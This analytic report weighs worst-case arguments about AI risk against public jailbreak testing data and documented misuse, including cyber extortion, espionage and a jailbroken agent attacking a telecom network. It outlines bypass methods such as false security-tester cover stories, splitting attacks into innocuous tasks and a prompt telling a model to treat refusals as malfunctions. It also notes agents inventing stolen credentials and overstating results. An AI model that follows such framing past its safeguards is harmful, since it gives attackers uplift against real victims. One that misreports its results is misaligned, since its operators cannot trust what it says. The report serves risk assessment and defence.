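# Jailbreakable language models and the harm they have caused: a test of worst-case arguments about AI risk

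## Universal jailbreaks and the argument they are used to test

A jailbreak is a way of using an AI model that gets past its safeguards, meaning anything the developer adds to stop harmful use. Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Testers have found jailbreaks in such products for years, including some that unlock a wide range of uses the developer meant to forbid, but nobody has traced a catastrophe to a jailbreak.

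Those two facts are now evidence in a larger dispute about AI risk, over whether finding a flaw that an adversary could exploit shows that a system is dangerous.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

A language model learns chemistry, biology and computer security from its training text. Ideally, a developer would remove the dangerous parts of this knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that this has proved technically difficult and might damage too many legitimate uses. So most safeguards restrict access to dangerous abilities the model still has, and a jailbreak can unlock those abilities.

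Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists several layers of safeguards: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a chemical weapon. Access controls determine which model that person can use, since a developer may keep its least restricted version for customers it has vetted. Safety training, or refusal training, has taught the model to decline such requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check the exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity in every conversation, and suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that examines both sides. Monitoring happens afterwards, when the company searches past use for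 patterns of abuse and can ban the accounts behind them.

Stacking defences is an old idea in security, usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses the term for independent layers of defence, so that when one fails the others still hold. Most of these layers are lost with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. No company can monitor the traffic or ban the user's account, the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

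Layered safeguards also make the word "jailbreak" ambiguous. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied that a method announced by one hacker was a real jailbreak. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because a prompt can get past the model's refusals and still be stopped by a classifier, or get past a classifier and produce nothing of value.

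How much a jailbreak unlocks therefore matters more than whether one exists. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into grades. As a safety margin, the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of forbidden request, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them.

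Definitions of "universal" differ slightly in emphasis. The UK government's AI Security Institute stresses breadth across categories of harmful request in its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a tester at the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the technique must support a harmful process over many exchanges with the model, so a single toxic reply would not count. An attacker trying to build a weapon or work through a company's network will meet problems nobody could have listed in advance, and a narrow jailbreak fails at the first question it does not cover. In practice, "universal" often means broad within one field. The AI Security Institute itself uses the word for attacks that all aimed at biological misuse, so a universal jailbreak for biology may be useless to a hacker.

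### Misuse and misalignment

Jailbreaks are tools for misuse, in which a person wants the harm and directs the model towards it. In misalignment, the model pursues something nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI system, such as one whose confident answers pass human checks even though it has the information to know they are wrong. (They use "know" very broadly, so a bias picked up in training can qualify.) Their scheme also covers honest mistakes and harms that arise from interactions among many parties, and the categories can mix, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of its files.

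The distinction matters because the evidence from jailbreaks is almost entirely about misuse, while many of the most pessimistic arguments about AI concern misalignment. People still apply the evidence to misalignment. For example, an online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, treats the ease of jailbreaking as a sign that training has not given models the aims their developers intended. That inference needs its own argument, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked.

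### The argument from the worst case

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the people who warn them of AI catastrophe have no standard argument to respond to. The worst-case vulnerability argument is at least short enough to write down. It moves from "a failure exists that an adversary could find" to "the system is too dangerous to trust", and for jailbreaks it goes like this:

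1. A failure exists: some way of using the model gets past its safeguards.
2. Someone will find it.
3. Someone who finds it will want to use it.
4. Using it will produce great harm.
5. Therefore the system cannot be trusted.

Hardly anyone disputes that failures exist, and Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The next two premises rely on the large number of users. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If one user in a million had both the skill to find a jailbreak and the wish to kill people with it, there would be at least 700 attackers. The argument depends on that one-in-a-million rate, which is invented. It also requires that the same person have both the skill and the malice, or that a skilled person's jailbreak reach a malicious one. Many of the people who find jailbreaks are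 testers who report them to the developer.

The premise about great harm depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. The same model would provide none by finding it today, because every security scanner detects it. Testers usually measure whether the model complied, but the AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because it leaves out whether the answer was accurate and whether a novice could have used it.

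The Log4Shell example comes from Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and the scale follows the argument fairly closely. It scores discoverability, which affects whether someone will find the technique, and capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, which affect how much harm would follow. None of the four scores measures motive, so premise 3, that a finder will want to use the technique, remains an assumption.

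Developers who want to show that a model is safe can dispute the argument in two ways. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" case, in which the developer denies premise 4 by showing that the model could not cause severe harm even without safeguards. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs a "red teamed" case, in which testers try hard to break the safeguards. The developer then accepts premise 4 but argues, from how difficult the testers found it, that an attacker is unlikely to succeed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but nobody yet has a good way to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

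Shah and colleagues reason from the worst case instead of waiting to see what happens because, they argue, harm on a large enough scale has to be prevented before anyone has observed it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

Some people read the record as evidence against the argument. Anyone who looked has been able to find a working jailbreak, and no catastrophe has followed. They conclude that at least one step between "a flaw exists" and "great harm" must be much weaker than it sounds, and that worst-case vulnerabilities matter less than people feared.

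Others reply that the vulnerabilities didn't matter because the models were too weak to help an attacker much. On this view, the risk depends on effective exposure, the time during which models were both jailbreakable and capable enough to make a catastrophe possible, and that time may have been short. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* expresses the related worry that the stakes rise with every new release.

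### What counts as a catastrophe

Both camps start from the claim that no catastrophe has happened, which means little without a definition of one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the first American statute on the safety of the most advanced AI models, on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at a single incident that causes "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

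The rest of the statutory definition is narrow. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who steered a jailbroken model through a cyberattack step by step would clearly be misusing it, but the attack would fall outside the cyberattack clause however much damage it did. The definition also leaves out the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. This report therefore uses the statute's thresholds but not its list of conduct. Catastrophic misuse here means a deliberate act, aided by a model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one event.

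The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An analysis for a California Assembly committee describes an earlier draft of the bill that set it at more than 100, and a later Assembly analysis puts it at more than 50. The choice of threshold can determine what the record shows. The lowest threshold is realized harm, meaning damage to real people or organisations in which someone has documented a model's help, rather than harm that a test has shown to be possible. The record contains a good deal of harm by that standard. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images as well documented, although much of it may have needed no jailbreak. If the threshold were a million deaths, we could learn little from a few years without such an attack, because attacks on that scale hardly ever happen anyway. The result also depends on what counts as a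 "single incident". If a fraud ring used a model to take $100,000 from each of 20,000 people in separate thefts, the victims would lose $2 billion, but whether that was a catastrophe would depend on whether the thefts counted as one event.

### Why this case makes a useful test

Arguments about AI catastrophe often concern systems that nobody has built, or flaws that only a developer could see, so there is no history to check them against. Jailbreaks are one of the few exceptions. The flaw was publicly known, and it remained for years in products that hundreds of millions of people used. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* appeared in 2023, and in June 2026 Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on programming and AI, was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks the paper described. Cybersecurity Dive reported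 that in 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Publishing a jailbreak did not reliably lead to a fix. Futurism described work at Ben-Gurion University in which a technique more than seven months old still succeeded against many leading chatbots.

So attackers did not need secret knowledge, and the developers cannot claim that the flaw was unknown. These conditions are about as close as the subject comes to a natural experiment on a worst-case flaw.

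The test is not a clean one, because models became far more capable over the same years that their safeguards improved. Safeguards also improved unevenly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported no universal jailbreak with an estimated cost below $14,000 for two of the four leading models it covered. At least for the best-defended products, almost anyone could jailbreak them when there was least to gain by it.

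## How easily deployed models have been broken

The claim that testers have jailbroken every frontier model, meaning every model at the leading edge of the field, rests largely on work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has evaluated such models since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had evaluated more than 30 systems in some way by then, but it may have attacked the safeguards of fewer.

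With AISI's jailbreaks, the models gave out forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have. AISI also reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, in joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers can fix the weaknesses such tests find. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a newsletter from FAR.AI, reports that the group's attacks on GPT-5 prompted OpenAI to make fixes. Some of the reported attacks may therefore no longer work on the product people use.

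### Minutes and hours of expert time

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to get past them. In its best-known comparison, it tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took ten minutes to break, because the tester could use a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the tester had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

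The comparison shows that a developer can make a model much harder to break, but it is weaker evidence of a general trend because it involves only two models. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carried out the attacks, presented the same numbers in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and called expert time a "pretty rough metric". Seven hours is still less than a working day for one specialist, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

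The improvement was also concentrated in biology, where companies had invested most. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (an R² of 0.097). The institute attributes the progress in resisting attacks to the effort companies put into defences. A company that puts in less effort can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to break.

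Open-weight models have improved least, though they may still appear safe when asked directly for harmful help. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% of requests once they had bypassed its safeguards.

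### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard lets outsiders compare different companies' safeguards, whereas AISI does not name the models it compares, and companies usually measure their safeguards against their own previous products. In the week of July 13, 2026, FAR.AI researchers ran the same attacks on flagship models from four American developers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of which they adapted from public papers, code repositories and online forums. Software can combine these in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The harmful requests covered five fields: biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear weapons. The team dropped combinations that did badly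 on a small sample of requests and tested the rest on 72 requests per field. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
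| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The two weaker models were easier for an expert to break than one would expect from the dollar figures. About 77% of the hand-built combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 46% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker with that tester's experience would hardly have needed to search. The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations blindly, which makes them better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

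Timm and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology, an exception that matters for the worst scenarios, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that an attack costing $58 worked on the model in every field. Even the expert's combinations, which had produced ten universal jailbreaks against the earlier Grok 4.3, produced none for biology against Grok 4.5. The model could still be jailbroken in chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear weapons.

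Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection to the raw counts, since FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were correct or how much uplift they gave. Developers have started working on common ways to grade severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November.

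Still, severity cannot explain the gap between the models, because all four faced the same requests. Google also cannot rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect, known as the "jailbreak tax", but they also cite newer research that found it disappears as models become more capable.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need as much caution as the high counts, because both models could still have many universal jailbreaks. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 combinations that is 0.3%, or 300,000 working universal jailbreaks out of 100 million possible combinations. The expert's 500 failures make a number that large less plausible, but they do not show that there are none. FAR.AI's automated grader also missed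 some successes, including a third of the biology answers that human reviewers had marked as jailbroken.

The larger gap in the test is that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a particular model during the attack, including one that Davies and others published in 2026. Timm and colleagues describe these attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive, and a determined attacker would still use them. So the leaderboard shows only that two companies had blocked the cheap, well-known attacks and two others had not.

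### Rare failures and many attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, instead measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models released in November 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 2.9% of attempts for biological weapons. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

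Even these low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1.4%, an attacker has a 51% chance of success within 50 attempts and a 94% chance within 200. At 5.7%, twelve attempts give an even chance.

A failure can escape testers and still turn up in public, because the public makes far more attempts than any test team can. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a million attempts. A developer who runs 10,000 attacks before release has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. Suppose also that, after release, one in 10,000 of the 700 million weekly users of AI systems tries an attack once a week. That makes 70,000 attempts a week, or about 3.6 million in the first year, with a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. The failure rate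 and the share of attackers are invented, but the developer's disadvantage does not depend much on the exact values.

Developers can partly make up for this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated, for each of a modest number of requests, how likely the model was to produce the harmful behaviour. Most requests had a tiny probability, and a few had a much larger one. The largest probabilities grew predictably as the researchers added requests, so they could project how large these would get with up to a thousand times as many. Such a forecast assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which stops being true when someone invents a new kind of attack.

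An attack that succeeds only occasionally is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak. Someone who needed ten separate answers about a chemical weapon from GPT-6.2 Astra would have to make about 700 attempts on average at a 1.4% success rate, and the developer could notice any of them. With a universal jailbreak that works three quarters of the time, they would need about 13. Gray Swan's rates therefore show that the newest safeguards still sometimes fail, but not that anyone can get sustained help from the models they protect.

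Attackers differ in skill, which the calculation ignores. Gray Swan's published contest statistics list 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, an average success rate of 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The models also varied in how hard they were to break, but all 24 in the company's November contest were broken at least once. The most resistant, GPT-6.1 Terra, was broken in 0.3% of attempts.

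Unlike people who enter contests, most users have not chosen to practise attacking models. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers more than two million real conversations from outside contests, some with general chatbots and some from communities devoted to jailbreaking. Even in the specialist communities, jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations by measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text. The attempts did not become more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic.

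The study's conclusion that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become seems too strong. It measured how complicated a text is, but a clever attack can be short and plain. Even with two million conversations, it could also easily have missed the handful of experts the worst-case argument is about. The study is better evidence about everyone else. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot seem to use simple methods that do not improve much. Those methods would have been enough against the weaker models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but probably not against the stronger ones.

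### The models that held

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers about computer security, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim that month.

Anthropic rejected the claim, according to SecurityWeek. Fable 5 automatically passes requests in sensitive fields to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the company determined that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained general information that was already public. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but the company said its separate classifiers were still working. It also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone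 had bypassed those safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

Anthropic was judging its own product, and people reviewing past use can find only the breaches they can recognise. FAR.AI's results from July are more persuasive because they come from outside the company, and they are consistent with Anthropic's account on the points they cover.

Later in July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on all the flagship models, but withheld it. FAR.AI's zeros do not refute this, since Pliny may have used a kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. Pliny's reputation for breaking models is a reason not to dismiss the claim, but the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Outsiders cannot test a technique they have not seen, and the dispute in June showed how much can depend on details such as which model wrote the answer.

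Later evidence points to narrower failures. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for the US Congress. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators then obtained information that they judged viable for planning attacks. They ran only four tests, across two scenarios, which is too few to tell whether one technique would unlock a wide range of requests. Still, the tests show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots could give harmful help to someone who persisted after a refusal.

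The lack of a confirmed universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger evidence if testers could speak freely. An AI Frontiers article describes non-disclosure agreements that suppress public reports of vulnerabilities. Independent researchers who try to get harmful answers also violate the developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article, runs FAR.AI and has a stake in making disclosure easier. Still, a tester who had broken one of these models might well be unable to report it.

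### What the premise can claim in December 2026

"Every frontier model has been jailbroken" is true if it means that testers have got each model to answer something it should have refused. Public tests support this for all the main American chatbots, but an occasional forbidden answer is not enough to support the worst-case argument.

If it means that every model has a known universal jailbreak, the claim was well supported up to late 2025 but is now too strong. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to its December 2025 report, and some leading models still had cheap ones in July 2026. Since then, public tests of the best-defended models have confirmed individual failures but no universal jailbreak.

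The narrower wording is enough to test the worst-case argument against the record. An attacker can choose which model to use, so a single breakable model creates an opportunity if it is capable enough to help. Through 2025, the attacker could have chosen any system that AISI tested. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still available to anyone whose requests Claude and ChatGPT had refused.

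## The harm recorded so far

People have used jailbreakable models to cause harm. Most of the well-documented cases involve Claude, although that may have more to do with Anthropic publishing detailed accounts of misuse than with criminals preferring Claude. Few of the attackers seem to have needed the universal jailbreaks that testers look for. A cover story was often enough, and some attackers asked for work that no safeguard was designed to stop.

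### Cyberattacks with Claude

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins and disguised malware as Microsoft software. It then used the stolen financial records to set each victim's ransom. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, with demands of $75,000 to $500,000 and occasionally more.

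Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. That total doesn't include cleanup costs or the harm to the patients and employees whose records the criminal took.

The criminal got past Claude's safeguards with a file of standing instructions that falsely described the user as a security tester working under contract. Companies hire people to break into their networks, so a contractor and a thief can make the same request, which made the lie hard to detect.

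*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators likewise told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

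Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's systems, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that any security tester could download, so Claude contributed labour rather than secret knowledge. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's monitoring caught the group after some intrusions had succeeded. The damage was stolen intelligence, and Anthropic does not estimate its monetary value.

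Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are its main cyberattacks:

| Attackers | What they obtained | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage operators linked to the Russian state | Mail from at least eight organisations, a drone maker's software, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
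| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and data on about 200 customers of another company | Did nearly all the work in the theft from the 200 customers |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency | Searched security products around the clock for unknown flaws |
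| Russian-speaking extortionists | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which they wanted $1.5–2.5 million | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in four days |
| One French-speaking activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Wrote attack code and helped build a tool for looking up members of a political movement by name |

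Anthropic found that none of these operations depended on a technique wholly new to defenders. The attackers used stolen passwords, deceptive emails and flaws that victims had not patched. AI let one or two people quickly do work that used to take a team. In one ShinyHunters attack, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. More automation did not always mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

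All the attackers in the table used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and the only misuse of that class of model in the report was an unauthorised attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is some evidence that the stronger safeguards worked. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But attackers had little opportunity to misuse Fable or Mythos, because Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public.

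The safeguards on the older models failed in different ways. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use Claude, so the activist's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. An Iranian building spying tools had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after splitting the work into small pieces.

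### A jailbroken agent inside a telecom network

The clearest case of an outright jailbreak came to light in November 2026 and involved a different model. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Malbear Labs discovered and named Operation Snowball. For more than two weeks, an AI agent running on a DeepSeek model attacked a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The attacker had given the model a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which told it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

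The attacker chose the target, told the agent not to touch three machines, and otherwise sent messages as brief as "Go on". When security software blocked one method, the agent switched to another without being told to. It also wrote its own replacement for a tool that the victim's defences had stopped. It got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then exploited flaws catalogued in 2013 and 2020. The model mainly saved the attacker effort, since a patient human could probably have done the same.

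The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details and a healthcare organisation's account data. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still used its default password, but it is unclear from Malbear's account whether any victim confirmed this. Claude invented results during the 2025 espionage campaign, so an agent's claims of success are weak evidence of damage.

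Attackers may turn to DeepSeek because its safeguards block less misuse. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes a hacker who chose DeepSeek because other companies' safeguards had blocked similar misuse. The autonomous attacks failed at login barriers, and the hacker stole data only through manual attacks using conventional methods.

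Other agents have been more effective. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. The headline gives the cost as $50.

### How many cyberattacks, and how serious

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. By November 17, 2026, the site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 incidents: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, a rate of about 200 a year.

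The attacks have become more numerous, and AI does some of the work itself in a growing share of them. In all 27 recorded cases from 2024, AI only assisted a human. It did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). Over the whole period, AI ran 25 attacks on its own.

Miessler grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that someone in a position to know, such as the AI company or the victim, has evidence like recovered prompts. Another 110 have "strong" evidence, usually a security firm's inference from traces such as code that looks machine-written. The remaining 33 are only suspected. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list also includes scams that use cloned voices and faces, which usually need no jailbreak.

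A count of attacks also doesn't measure their size. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure seriousness by scoring 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account's score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

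That increase does not mean that damage rose by the same proportion. Because the points add up, an account can score as risky without any known victim. Guru and colleagues designed the score that way to flag working malware before anyone used it. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also chose banned accounts with enough detail to classify, rather than a random sample.

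Two thirds of the accounts in the study, 560 of 832, used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. As of March 2026, most of these attackers were using Claude to prepare attacks, and a small minority, with some of the highest risk scores, were using it to carry out the later stages.

### Biological research without a known plot

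The documented biological cases involve no attack and no known plan for one. Anthropic's September report describes five cases, all involving working scientists whose research could help make either a medicine or a weapon. The company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026, a user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous in order to study it. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the developer had set up the platform to send a request to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused it. Anthropic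 banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as weakening it.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

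The classifiers interfered less with the other researchers. One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the application was about weakening a virus. They hardly interfered in the last two cases, which concerned toxins and venoms, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons. These researchers were experts studying new compounds that might become drugs.

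The safeguards did roughly what Anthropic intended, and determined experts worked around them by changing models, accounts or wording. No one is known to have been hurt. But if none of these people wanted to hurt anyone, their cases cannot show whether the safeguards would have stopped someone who did. The report's seven areas of misuse do not include chemical weapons, so it provides no evidence about them.

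Some people with access to these models may want to cause serious harm. AI Frontiers reports that some former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

### Boko Haram and other armed attackers

The strongest evidence that people who kill have used jailbreaks comes from former members of the same group. Antonia Juelich, a researcher with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 of them in northeast Nigeria, in 57 face-to-face sessions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said they had used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said they got help designing explosive devices, repairing weapons, choosing battlefield tactics and reviewing attacks.

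Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the interviewees said they got around safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and has taught it to Boko Haram commanders. Both Boko Haram factions then set up AI teams, which had five to 20 people according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

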